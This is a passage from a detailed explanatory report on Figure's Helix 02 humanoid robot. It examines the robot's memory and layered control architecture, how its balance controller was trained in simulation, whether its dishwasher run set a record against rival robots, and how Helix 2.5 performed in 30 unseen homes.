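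Dai and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on the same base model. They built 16 simulated tasks that can't be done from the current view alone, such as putting a set number of cubes in a bin. The model without memory completed 18% of attempts on average, and the best version with memory completed 45%. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) later raised the best result to 67%. People who chose the next step from the same videos, while a computer carried out the movements, reached 90.5%.

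On a real robot arm, Dai and colleagues ran each version 40 times across four tasks:

| Memory | Putting away a set number of fruits | Redrawing a pattern | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Earlier steps, in words | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 19 of 40 |
| Earlier camera images | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 25 of 40 |

Words worked better for counting, and images for reproducing a movement. A dishwasher run is closer to the fruit task, since the robot mainly has to know which steps it has finished. It is also easier than the fruit task, because a kitchen provides visual clues that the researchers deliberately removed from their tests. One of the paper's authors works at Figure, but nothing in the paper indicates which kind of memory Helix 02 uses.

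In the January run, the robot most likely relied mainly on what it could see at the time, perhaps with a short history to keep track of hidden objects and some record of progress in System 2. Figure could test this by stopping the robot when the rack is half empty, restarting the software to clear any stored memory, and seeing whether the robot goes on unloading. If it did so reliably, it wouldn't need a memory for that part of the chore. Figure hasn't published a test like this.

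### Is Helix 02 a "single neural system"?

Figure describes Helix 02 as "a single neural system" that controls the whole body directly from camera images. This description is hard to reconcile with the system's three layers, but part of it is true and important.

System 1 uses one network to receive all the sensor readings and set targets for all the joints, work that robot builders usually divide. It can therefore learn to use the hip and hands together, as when the robot closes a drawer with its hip because its hands are full.

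Other parts are still separate. System 2 outputs goals, System 1 outputs joint targets, and System 0 outputs motor commands. In the first Helix, Systems 1 and 2 ran on different processors inside the robot. System 0 takes no camera images, and it learned in simulation to copy recorded human movement. The Decoder wrote that Helix 02 controls the robot "through a single neural network", which is accurate for the step from sensors to joint targets but not for the whole system. "Single neural system" is easier to defend, since a system can have several parts.

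The robot could drop a bowl because of a bad goal, bad joint targets, or a reach that System 0 couldn't carry out without losing balance. Retraining System 1 on more dish recordings might fix a bad grasp but not a balance problem in System 0.

"Single" could also mean that one trained network does every chore. Figure claimed this for the first Helix, but its later posts about Helix 02 are less clear. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* says the robot learned to clean up a living room "just by adding new data" and used the same architecture as before. The post calls Helix a single model that keeps learning, but doesn't show the version that tidied the living room also doing the dishes.

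### What Figure has not published

Figure gave fewer details about the upper layers of Helix 02 than it had about those of the first Helix.

| | First Helix, February 2025 | Helix 02, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of System 2 | 7 billion parameters | Not published |
| Goal updates per second | 7 to 9 | Not published |
| Size of System 1 | 80 million parameters | Not published |
| Sets of movement targets per second | 200 | 200 |
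| Body parts under System 1's control | Upper body | Whole body |
| Demonstration data for Systems 1 and 2 | About 500 hours of teleoperation, all behaviours together | Not published |

The old numbers may not apply to the new system. Figure had already enlarged part of System 1 by 50% for package sorting in 2025, and Helix 02 has more sensor data to process and more joints to control.

The bigger gap is in the training data, because Figure doesn't say how many hours of dishwashing it recorded, or whether people produced the recordings by teleoperating a robot or by doing the dishes themselves. More hours helped in Figure's package-sorting tests. With 10 hours of demonstrations, the robot took 6.84 seconds per package and turned 88.2% of the barcodes the right way. With 60 hours, it took 4.31 seconds and got 94.4% right, and Figure thought that still more data would help. The dishwasher run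 may well have taken more than 60 hours of recordings, since it has many different steps across a whole room, while package sorting repeats one short job at one conveyor belt.

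## How does it walk and keep its balance while carrying dishes?

System 0, the fastest of Helix 02's three networks, has to carry out System 1's joint targets without tipping the robot over.

### The balance problem

A robot standing still stays upright as long as its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is above its area of support. With both feet down, this area covers the soles and the floor between them. Walking is harder because the centre of mass keeps moving beyond the standing foot, and the robot has to place its other foot in time to avoid falling.

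Dishes held out in front pull the centre of mass forward, so the robot has to lean back. Harithas, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, give a general formula for how far a robot must shift its body to offset forces on its hands. For a load that only pulls straight down, it reduces to

$$\Delta c = \frac{F d}{m g}$$

Here Δc is the shift, F is the weight of the load in newtons, d is how far in front of the feet the hands are, m is the robot's mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. If a 65-kilogram robot holds 2 kilograms of bowls 40 centimetres in front of its feet, its body has to move back by 1.2 centimetres. With 6 kilograms of stoneware plates, the shift would be 3.7 centimetres.

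The robot can balance easily on two feet, but to lift the dishwasher door with one foot, it has to stand on the other. If the sole of the standing foot is 10 centimetres wide, the robot's centre of mass can be at most 5 centimetres to either side of the middle. The robot must move its weight over the standing foot before it raises the other. The door then presses down on the raised foot and tips the robot forward. If it presses with 30 newtons at a point 30 centimetres in front of the standing foot, the body has to move back 1.4 centimetres to compensate, and this distance changes as the door rises.

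Steps also change what the arms can reach. If the robot steps 10 centimetres closer to a shelf, it has to bend its arm more to put the bowls in the same place. This brings the bowls closer to its body, which moves the centre of mass again.

### Separate controllers and fixed rules

The older approach uses separate controllers for walking and grasping, with fixed rules for switching between them. Engineers can test each controller on its own, and when something goes wrong they can usually tell which one failed.

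Problems can arise when the robot switches from walking to reaching. Suppose it stops 8 centimetres short of the rack, which the rules count as close enough. The arm can't reach the bowl, and the arm controller can't move the legs. An engineer can add a rule for taking one more step, but the rule may fail when the other hand holds a stack or the open door is in the way. Switching also takes time. A one-second pause before each of the 61 actions in Figure's count would add about a minute to the four-minute run.

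Many robot builders now use a single learned controller for the whole body, beneath the layers that choose the task. *HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes this as the common approach and also calls the bottom layer "System 0". Figure's System 0 is therefore a familiar kind of controller, and published work on similar ones helps fill in details that Figure has left out.

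### From human movement to robot movement

Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion retargeted to the robot's joints. Retargeting adapts a recorded movement to a body with different proportions. If a robot with shorter thighs copied a person's joint angles, its feet might hang above the floor or sink into it. Retargeting software searches for angles that preserve the movement as closely as the robot's limits allow.

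Figure doesn't describe its recordings, but NVIDIA has published details of a similar system. For *SONIC* (2025), Luo, Yuan and colleagues retargeted about 700 hours of motion capture to the Unitree G1, a compact humanoid. They removed movements the robot couldn't perform in an empty simulation, such as climbing stairs and sitting on chairs, which left 611 hours. Less than 5% of the clips came from the category for props and object handling. Others showed dancing, gestures and sword fighting.

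A retargeted recording contains positions but not the motor forces needed to reach them. If the robot simply replayed it, small errors would add up until the robot fell. The network has to learn the forces and corrections by practising.

### Practice in simulation

Figure used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. With motion recordings, the practice usually goes like this:

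1. The simulator places a virtual robot in a pose from a recording.
2. The network receives the robot's current state and the movement to follow, and outputs commands for the joints.
3. The simulator calculates how the robot moves, including the forces where its feet touch the floor.
4. A formula scores how closely the result matches the recording.
5. After many such steps, training adjusts the network so that commands that led to higher scores become more likely.

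Figure ran more than 200,000 copies of the simulation in parallel. At normal speed, they would together produce almost 23 years of practice in an hour. The Decoder calls large-scale parallel simulation a standard approach, and *SONIC* supports this. NVIDIA ran about 524,000 simulated robots for seven days, with 4,096 on each of 128 graphics processors.

### How the score teaches balance

Figure hasn't published the formula it used to score System 0. It says only that the network learned to track human motion, without separate scores for walking, turning, crouching or reaching.

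The usual formula for this goes back to Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, who taught animated characters to walk, kick and do backflips in a physics simulation. At each moment, the character earns

$$r = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{ends}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{centre}}$$

and each of the four terms has the form

$$r_i = \exp(-k_i E_i)$$

E is the squared error summed over the joints or body parts the term covers, and k sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. A term with no error scores 1, so a perfect match earns 1 in total.

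As an example, suppose the recording shows a person raising one foot, and the simulated robot raises its foot 10 centimetres too low.

| Term | What it compares | k | Error in the example | Score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Joint angles, in radians | 2 | Hip off by 0.1, knee by 0.2, so E = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Velocity | Joint speeds, in radians per second | 0.1 | Hip and knee each off by 1, so E = 2 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
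| Ends | Positions of hands and feet, in metres | 40 | One foot off by 0.1, so E = 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Centre | Position of the centre of mass, in metres | 10 | Off by 0.05, so E = 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | | 0.87 |

The mistake lowers the robot's score by 0.13 at that moment. A fall lowers the total far more, because Peng and colleagues ended the attempt whenever the head or trunk hit the ground, and the character scored zero for the rest of it. Their network acted 30 times a second, so a fall with two seconds left would lose 60 scores. The network therefore scores higher if it puts a foot 10 centimetres from where the person did and stays upright than if it copies the step exactly and falls. It learns to balance this way even though no term in the formula measures balance directly.

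This example only illustrates the method, and Figure may use different terms and weights, as later systems do. Luo and colleagues, for instance, subtract points for jerky commands and for wrists that rotate too fast. These penalties would also help a robot carry a stack of bowls, but neither formula measures whether the robot is still holding them. Helix 02 relies mainly on System 1 for that grip.

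### From the simulator to the kitchen

A simulated robot is never exactly like the real one. Its motors may be slightly too strong, or the simulated floor may have more grip than a real kitchen floor. A network trained under one fixed set of conditions can come to depend on them and make the real robot fall over.

Domain randomization deals with this by varying the conditions during training. Figure says it did this extensively for System 0 but doesn't list what it varied. Luo and colleagues varied how slippery the floor was, moved the centre of mass of the robot's trunk by up to 10 centimetres and pushed the robot at random. They also added errors to the movements it had to follow. Training with such errors should matter for a system like Helix 02 too, because System 1's targets are noisier than recordings of people.

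Figure had already used domain randomization for a walking controller. Its March 2025 post *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* shows ten Figure 02 robots walking with the same network and no adjustments for individual machines. In training, the simulated robots had to cope with varied ground, trips, slips and shoves.

NVIDIA compared a real G1 robot with a simulated one on 124 movements. The real robot attempted each movement once and completed 123, while the simulated robot completed all 124. On average, the real robot's upper body was almost as accurate as the simulated one's, but its feet were 54 millimetres from their target positions, compared with 29 millimetres in simulation. An error of 5 centimetres rarely matters for an ordinary step, but it could make a foot miss the edge of a dishwasher door.

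System 0 has 10 million parameters. On the real robot, it takes in System 1's targets, the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's base. It sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second, or five times for each set of targets. If the weight of a bowl pulls the arm below its target, the joint readings show the error and the next command can correct it a thousandth of a second later.

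A robot can stay upright with a slower network than Figure's. NVIDIA's network outputs new joint targets only 50 times a second, and a simple fixed controller at each joint moves the joint between updates. A faster network may help more with sudden contacts, such as a foot hitting a door, but Figure hasn't published a comparison.

### The code that System 0 replaced

Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The number roughly indicates how much work engineers had put into rules for movement, but it doesn't measure how much better the robot became. Figure doesn't describe the old code in detail or compare it with System 0 on the same task. It's also unclear when all these lines were last in use, since Figure had already introduced its learned walking controller in March 2025.

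A robot with a learned controller still needs ordinary code. NVIDIA's system, for example, has a written procedure for standing up at the start and a check that stops the robot if a joint moves too fast. Learned controllers are also harder to repair in one respect, because an engineer can look for a faulty rule in C++ and change it, but can't trace a stumble to one parameter among 10 million. The usual remedy is to train the controller more, then retest everything the robot could do before.

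### Who closes the drawer?

System 0 can keep the robot upright while it closes a drawer with its hip, but it had no camera input in January, so it couldn't detect whether a drawer was open or where it was. System 1 has to get this information from its camera input and set joint targets that move the hip towards the drawer.

System 1 could push the drawer by setting targets slightly beyond the drawer's front. Harithas and colleagues use this method for hands. The joints act like springs, so a hand that can't reach its target presses against whatever is in the way. If the body had a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre at the hip, a target 4 centimetres past the drawer front would produce a push of 20 newtons.

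The drawer pushes back on the robot just as hard. Dang and colleagues calculate that, to offset a sideways force, a foot has to land further out by a distance equal to the force times its height above the floor, divided by the robot's weight. For a 65-kilogram robot and a force of 20 newtons at a height of 80 centimetres, this distance is 2.5 centimetres. A standing robot can instead lean towards the drawer by the same amount. But the resistance drops when the drawer starts to slide and jumps when it shuts, so System 0 has to keep correcting the lean.

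The recordings of people may have helped with the sideways sway, but they capture body positions, not the drawer's resistance. Some training methods even penalize contact with the hip. Luo and colleagues subtract 0.1 points whenever a part of the body other than the wrists and ankles touches something with more than one newton of force. This is small compared with the 7 points available for following the movement, so it wouldn't rule out a hip push, but it would still discourage one. Figure doesn't say whether it used a similar penalty or simulated any furniture.

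Lifting the dishwasher door with a foot is split between the two systems in much the same way. System 1 has to find the edge of the door and set targets for the leg, and System 0 has to shift the robot's weight over the other foot and hold it there. NVIDIA tested a similar combination by connecting a vision-language-action model to its balance controller. A robot using this setup opened a bin by stepping on a pedal in 7 of 10 attempts. When it also had to fetch a can and throw it into the bin, it succeeded in 6 of 10.

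The same experiment suggests that good balance alone isn't enough. In the successful version, the upper model sent its commands in a compact code that the balance controller had learned during training. When it sent explicit body poses instead, success on the pedal task fell from 70% to 20%, and the robot never completed the task with the can. Small errors in the poses led to large errors in the movement. System 1 in Helix 02 also outputs explicit positions, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to assume Helix 02 has the same problem.

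### Loads that the simulation leaves out

People usually carry nothing during motion capture, so the recordings don't show how a person leans back when carrying a heavy stack. A controller trained only on these movements may never have been trained with a load.

Harithas and colleagues tested several such controllers in simulation by applying a steady force to each hand of a G1. Without a load, the controllers did about equally well. As the force rose to 20 newtons per hand, about the weight of 2 kilograms, the existing controllers failed more often and their average position error more than doubled. The robot mostly kept the right pose but drifted across the floor. It drifted much less with a new controller trained with forces on the robot's hands, which had a success rate 10.7 percentage points above that of the best alternative.

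Humanoids can carry heavier loads with the right training. In *HEFT*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that L7, a 175-centimetre, 65-kilogram humanoid, could topple during a turn or a squat under a load it could manage while standing still. They divided the movements into five-second pieces, estimated the heaviest load the robot could bear in each, and trained it with loads up to that limit. In simulation, the robot then completed 90% of movements with 25 kilograms in its hands, compared with 80% when training ignored these limits. The real robot, under a person's remote control, walked and squatted with 24 kilograms.

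So a full-size robot can carry far more than a stack of plates if it has been trained with loads. Figure doesn't say whether System 0 was trained this way. The January run is only a mild test of carrying loads, because plastic dishes are light.

### Movements and surfaces that the training leaves out

Gaps in the human recordings seem to matter less, as long as the new movement resembles familiar ones. In simulation, NVIDIA's controller completed 98.5% of movements from categories missing from its training data, compared with 99.2% of new recordings from familiar categories. But the test was lenient. A movement counted as a failure only if the height of the robot's trunk, hands or feet was off by more than 25 centimetres, and where the robot ended up in the room didn't affect the result.

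These unfamiliar movements were also things people do on a flat, clear floor. Lifting an appliance door with one foot while holding dishes is rarer, and Figure doesn't say whether its 1,000 hours contain anything like it. System 0 may have had to combine what it learned from people standing on one leg with what it learned from people holding their arms out in front.

Domain randomization also has gaps, because engineers can vary only the conditions they think of. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual method varies a fixed list of settings, while real robots differ from simulated ones in more complicated ways. They instead disturbed the simulated motors by amounts that depended on what the robot was doing, and their humanoid walked more reliably under conditions absent from its training.

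System 0 also had no camera input in January, so it could respond to a step or a sloping floor only once the surface affected the robot's joints or body motion. In April 2026, Figure announced a version with "perception-conditioned whole-body control". TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) reports that the newer System 0 uses stereo cameras to deal with stairs and uneven ground, and that a robot running Helix climbed a short ladder. Figure gave no success rate for the climb and hasn't shown how the robot would climb while carrying something.

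## Was it the longest task a humanoid robot had done on its own?

The dishwasher task was not the longest by duration, since another Figure robot had sorted packages for a full hour almost eight months earlier. The claim is more defensible if "longest" refers to a chain of different steps, with later ones depending on earlier ones, and if only walking robots count.

### What Figure claimed

Figure believed the run was the "longest horizon, most complex task completed autonomously by a humanoid robot to date", a claim limited to humanoids. Ngo's headline presented this belief as fact: the robot "completes longest fully autonomous task".

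Later in the same post, Figure made a bolder claim, calling the run "the most complex autonomous manipulation sequence demonstrated to date". It left out "we believe" and did not limit the comparison to humanoids, so the claim also covers robot arms and wheeled machines.

Roboticists call the length of a task its "horizon", and they can measure it in several ways, the simplest of which is time. A count of steps isn't affected by pauses or slow movements, but it depends on what the counter treats as one step, as with Figure's count of 61 actions. A stricter measure counts only different steps that depend on one another, such as opening the dishwasher and then pulling out the rack. "Most complex" is vaguer than "longest" because there is no agreed way to measure complexity.

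### An hour of packages

The newsletter Superintelligence reproduces a post of 7 June 2025 in which Figure announced "60 minutes of uninterrupted logistics work". A Figure 02 robot at a conveyor belt picked up packages, including boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags, and turned each one so that its barcode faced down for the scanner. According to Figure, the robot patted wrinkled plastic flat so the scanner could read the label, and pushed one package along while reaching for the next.

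Rivière and Denain describe the video as uncut, and Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour* reports that the work required no direct intervention. The run was therefore autonomous in the same way as the dishwasher run, and it lasted 15 times as long.

Figure said its robots turned about 95% of labels correctly, up from about 70% a few months before, and took an average of 4.05 seconds per package, down from about 5. It said only that the network that reached 4.05 seconds stayed above 92% accuracy, so that network may not have reached 95%.

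Rivière and Denain also estimated that the robot was more than 95% reliable over the hour, and noted that it sometimes struggled but recovered. They judged it about four times slower than an average worker, while Figure said its speed was approaching a human's. If the robot took 4.05 seconds per package, a worker four times as fast would handle about one package a second. Either they overestimated the gap or the robot was slower in the video than in Figure's tests.

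At Figure's average speed, the robot would have handled about 890 packages in the hour. Even at only three steps per package (pick it up, turn it, put it down), the sorting run was also longer by number of steps, with nearly 2,700 compared with 61 in the kitchen.

Figure 02 worked far longer at the BMW plant. The investment research firm Sacra reports ten-hour shifts over 11 months, with more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded. But those hours were spread over many shifts, and it isn't clear how often people stepped in, so this is weaker evidence that the robot did a long task on its own.

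### Why sorting is a different kind of long task

If the sorting robot leaves a label facing the wrong way, the scanner misses that package, but the next one is no harder to handle. At 95% accuracy, about 44 of the 890 packages would end up facing the wrong way, and the hour would still look like a success. Nearly all the steps that depend on each other involve a single package, so the longest chain lasts about four seconds.

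In the kitchen, a mistake can cause problems later in the task. If the robot leaves a clean bowl in the rack, a dirty one may have nowhere to go. A plate that sticks out can stop the rack from sliding in, and then the door won't close and the wash can't start. The robot may have made the mistake two minutes earlier, when nothing looked wrong.

On the conveyor belt, the robot is usually back in a familiar situation when the next package arrives, but in the kitchen, a cup that falls onto the open dishwasher door stays there until the robot deals with it.

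Still, the 61 actions don't form a single chain, since many of them can happen in any order. The shortest sequence that includes every stage of the chore might look like this:

1. Walk to the dishwasher.
2. Open the door.
3. Pull out the rack.
4. Take out a clean dish.
5. Carry it to the cabinet.
6. Put it away.
7. Return to the dirty dishes.
8. Put one in the rack.
9. Push the rack in.
10. Close the door.
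11. Start the wash.

Most of the other actions would repeat the middle of this list with another dish. By this measure, the kitchen run has a chain of about 11 steps and the sorting run about three. The kitchen run's chain is still longer, but by much less than the comparison of 61 actions with one package suggests. The robot also has to finish the repeated unloading steps before it can start loading.

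### Sunday's table-to-dishwasher run

The strongest rival came from Sunday Robotics, ten weeks before Figure's video. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes a run in which its robot, Memo, clears a dining table, dumps the food waste, loads a dishwasher and operates it. Sunday counted 68 interactions, 33 of them unique, with 21 objects, and the robot travelled more than 130 feet (about 40 metres). The company called this "the most complex task ever done by a robot autonomously".

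Sunday's count is higher than Figure's, 68 to 61. The real gap may be larger, because Figure's 61 may include walks, while Sunday counted "dexterous interactions" and reported the distance travelled separately. But neither company has published its counting rule, so a difference of seven means little.

The 33 unique interactions are more informative, because they show how much of the run was repetition. Figure gave no such number for its run, although one would have helped support the words "most complex". Memo also handled ceramic plates, metal cutlery and wine glasses, at one point holding two of the glasses in one hand. Figure's robot handled plastic dishes and no cutlery.

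Figure's run was harder in other ways. The robot emptied the dishwasher before filling it, so it had to keep clean and dirty dishes apart, and it had to balance on two legs throughout. There is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of handling a wine glass with that of balancing on two legs, so nobody can say which run was more complex overall. Figure's broader claim, which omits the word "humanoid", therefore has little support.

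The narrower claim still holds because Memo has wheels. The robot directory Humanoid Guide lists it as a "wheeled, semi-humanoid home robot". Someone who counts a robot with a humanlike upper body and a wheeled base as a humanoid would have good reason to dispute Figure's record.

### Atlas and the robots of Physical Intelligence

Boston Dynamics' Atlas does have legs. In August 2025 the company and Toyota Research Institute released a video of Atlas sorting parts of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Boston Dynamics describes three subtasks:

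- Atlas takes Spot's legs from a cart, folds them and puts them on a shelf.
- It takes face plates from the cart, pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and puts them in.
- It turns to a bin behind it and moves the remaining parts into a truck by the handful.

One learned policy did all of this in an uncut video, stepping, squatting and setting its feet wide apart as needed. Toyota UK's *AI-powered robot developed by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025) adds that Atlas coped when the box moved and partly closed, and when items lay on the floor outside the box. Early versions of the policy couldn't handle such surprises, so the developers recorded examples of the robot recovering from them and retrained the network. Figure reported no deliberate disturbances of this kind in its kitchen demonstration.

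Atlas received a new written prompt at the start of each subtask, so its run could count as three shorter tasks in a row. The same may be true of Figure's robot, because Figure hasn't said whether it worked from one instruction or several. The descriptions suggest that Figure's robot covered more ground and completed a longer sequence of actions, but Boston Dynamics gave no duration or number of steps for Atlas to confirm this.

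Figure also claimed that the kitchen run was the first "such long horizon" control of a humanoid from camera images to whole-body movement. The policy on Atlas had already turned images into target positions for the hands, torso and feet. It sent them through the interface that human operators used, which relied on a conventional controller for balance. Figure's robot instead balanced with a learned network. Figure could therefore have been first only in the length of the run or in this use of a learned network.

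Physical Intelligence's kitchen work is harder to rank because it consists of many separate chores rather than a single long run. Its π0.5 model puts dishes in the sink and wipes up spills, including in homes that were not in its training data. The company acknowledges that the model "does not always succeed on the first try". In 2026, Torne and colleagues at the company tested kitchen jobs that required up to 15 minutes of memory, nearly four times the length of Figure's run. These robots have arms on wheeled bases, so their results don't contradict a claim about humanoids.

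| Run | Robot type | Duration | Steps | Walking or wheels | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, package sorting, June 2025 | Humanoid | 60 minutes | About 890 packages, at the average speed | Stood at a conveyor belt | About 95% of labels |
| Boston Dynamics and Toyota, Atlas, August 2025 | Humanoid | Not given | Three subtasks | Walking, over a small area | None |
| Sunday, table to dishwasher, November 2025 | Semi-humanoid | Not given | 68, of which 33 unique | Wheels | None |
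| Figure, dishwasher, January 2026 | Humanoid | 4 minutes | 61 | Walking, across a kitchen | None |

### How small was the field?

Figure's claim is limited to humanoids, which excludes Memo, Physical Intelligence's robots and the DYNA Robotics robot that folded napkins for 24 hours. The claim doesn't mention walking, but the post is about combining walking with handling objects. If walking is a condition, humanoids that work in one spot are also excluded, including Figure's own package sorter.

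That leaves few rivals. Rivière and Denain published their survey two weeks after the dishwasher video, and the other humanoids they describe doing household chores were far behind. A Unitree G1 watered plants but spilled water on the floor and poured some onto the leaves. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin but didn't walk during the task. 1X's Neo also watered plants, but apparently not autonomously.

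The survey compared robots of every shape and rated Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete. It was not designed to check the record, and it could have missed something. But a walking humanoid that had finished a longer household chore would have been an obvious one to include.

Figure's claim is therefore probably true if it is limited to walking humanoids and to tasks whose steps differ and depend on one another. Among these runs, only Atlas's came close. The record is less impressive than it sounds, because few companies had shown a walking humanoid doing any long chore on its own.

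### Longer runs after January 2026

Figure passed its own one-hour mark in May 2026 with a package-sorting livestream that it had planned to run for eight hours. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the robots continued past 24 hours by handing over to one another. Adcock said they had sorted more than 30,000 packages by the first morning with "zero failures".

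The stream eventually reached 200 hours and 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. That is one package every 2.9 seconds, clearly faster than in 2025. heise online describes the run as free of hardware problems, though some labels may still have faced the wrong way. Three robots shared the work in shifts, according to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*, which covers the first eight hours, so no single robot worked for all 200.

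One robot kept going for longer in October. Adcock reported that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days without a break, covering 348 miles in about 1.2 million steps, and was still walking when he posted the numbers. The test began as a side project to strain the robot until something failed. Schock (2026), in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*, takes the test as evidence that the joints last, but not that the robot is ready for everyday use. Walking on a treadmill is an even more repetitive task than sorting packages.

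Figure's later household videos are closer to the dishwasher run. In March 2026 the company showed a robot tidying a living room. The robot sprayed a dirty surface and wiped it with a towel, then slung the towel over its shoulder to free its hands. It held a bin while scooping toy blocks into it, tossed a pillow onto the couch and turned a remote control around in its hand to switch off the television. It also sidestepped between the couch and the coffee table.

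These actions seem more varied than loading and unloading dishes, and some involve tools. But fewer of them depend on each other. The robot has to spray before it wipes, for example, but it can toss the pillow at almost any point. Figure gave no duration or action count for this video and didn't claim a record, so it's unclear whether the living-room chore was longer.

The bedroom video of May 2026 was shorter. Two robots took less than two minutes to open doors, hang up clothes, put away headphones, close a book, throw out rubbish, push in a chair and make a bed. Both ran the same policy, with no shared planner and no messages between them. When one robot pulled the comforter, the other had to adjust to the movement it saw through its own cameras.

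Here each robot's next step depends on what the other has just done, which wasn't the case in the dishwasher run. Figure claimed a first for that cooperation, not for the length of the task.

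## Would the robot manage in a kitchen it had not been trained in?

According to 极客公园, a robot running Helix 02 learned to wash up in one kitchen and often needed new data before it could work in another. In its January post, Figure showed one kitchen, reported no test in another, and didn't say where the training data came from. That became known in September 2026, when Figure released Helix 2.5 and described how it differed from Helix 02. 华尔街见闻 and 极客公园 both report that Figure had trained Helix 02 on data gathered in the places where the robots would work.

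The kitchen in the video was almost certainly familiar to the robot, so the video is no evidence that it could unload a dishwasher in a kitchen it had not been trained in.

*RDT2*, a paper about a general-purpose robot model, notes that most robot systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware used in training. Helix 02 could probably recognise an unfamiliar dishwasher because of its pretrained vision-language model, but that doesn't ensure it could open one.

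### What goes wrong in the next kitchen

Suppose a network is trained on recordings of people loading plates a thousand times into the same rack, which has slots 2.5 centimetres apart. The network could predict their movements by finding the gap between two prongs, or by measuring from the first slot and adding 2.5 centimetres for each plate. Both methods would score equally well in training, because both match the recorded movements.

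In the next kitchen, the slots are 3 centimetres apart. The first method still works, but the second method is off by half a centimetre at the second slot and 1.5 centimetres at the fourth. The error at the fourth slot is more than the roughly one centimetre that Figure says a rack allows.

Other parts of a kitchen cause similar trouble:

- **Cabinet height.** If the new shelf is 10 centimetres higher than the old one, a robot that has learned the old height pushes the cup into the shelf's front edge. If the shelf is lower, the robot lets go of the cup in mid-air.
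- **Handles.** Fingers can hook behind a bar, but they have to pinch a knob, and a recessed grip may only be reachable from above. Recordings of one kind contain no examples of the others.
- **Lighting.** Sunlight can put a bright streak across a steel door, and a white cup that stood out against a dark counter may be hard to find on a pale one.
- **Layout.** A policy may have come to use the fridge as the cue for turning left towards the cabinets. In a mirror-image kitchen, it would turn the wrong way.

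Balance should carry over more easily, since System 0 worked without camera images and most kitchen floors are flat.

The usual remedy is to train on recordings from many kitchens with different racks. The model then has to find the gap to predict where people will put a plate, because adding 2.5 centimetres per plate no longer works. Recording robots in a hundred kitchens is slow and expensive, so Figure turned to recordings of people.

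### Index

Index is Figure's dataset of human activity. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* that the company pays people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. Figure had already tried learning from human video in Project Go-Big, for which it partnered with Brookfield, an owner of more than 100,000 homes.

The new dataset is far larger. In *Introducing Index*, Figure reported 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments to contributors, and committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over the following year. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports more than 90,000 weekly contributors and about 35 minutes of activity collected every second. At that rate, Figure collects as much footage in about 14 minutes as it used to train the first Helix (500 hours).

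Figure filters out unusable parts of that footage, checks for cheating, removes duplicates, rebalances the mix and adds descriptions in words, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Every 1,000 hours contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, a variety that a dataset from a single kitchen would lack.

Figure trained Helix 2.5 on Index alone, starting from random parameters instead of a ready-made vision-language model. It then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller set of data for each chore, producing separate policies for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds.

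Figure calls the resulting ability "zero-shot", which here means only that the homes and objects in the test were new. Figure had already collected data on all three chores in other places.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure published the test, which used a Figure 03 robot, on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026) called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics and said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for this purpose.

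*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's post, describes the rules for testing Helix 2.5 in 30 homes. Figure collected no data in those homes. It bought or set aside toys, towels and bedding for the test, then had an AI model and a person check that none of them appeared in the data for the chores. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors and furniture, dropped the towels in crumpled heaps and messed up the beds.

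Figure used one policy per chore in all 30 homes and made no adjustments between homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore within the time limits. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure. Figure ran the same test on a second set of policies, which had the same design and chore data but no training on Index.

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
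|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
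| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The last number should be 8%, as in Figure's chart, because 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. Figure's text has 9%, and many reports repeat it, including *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

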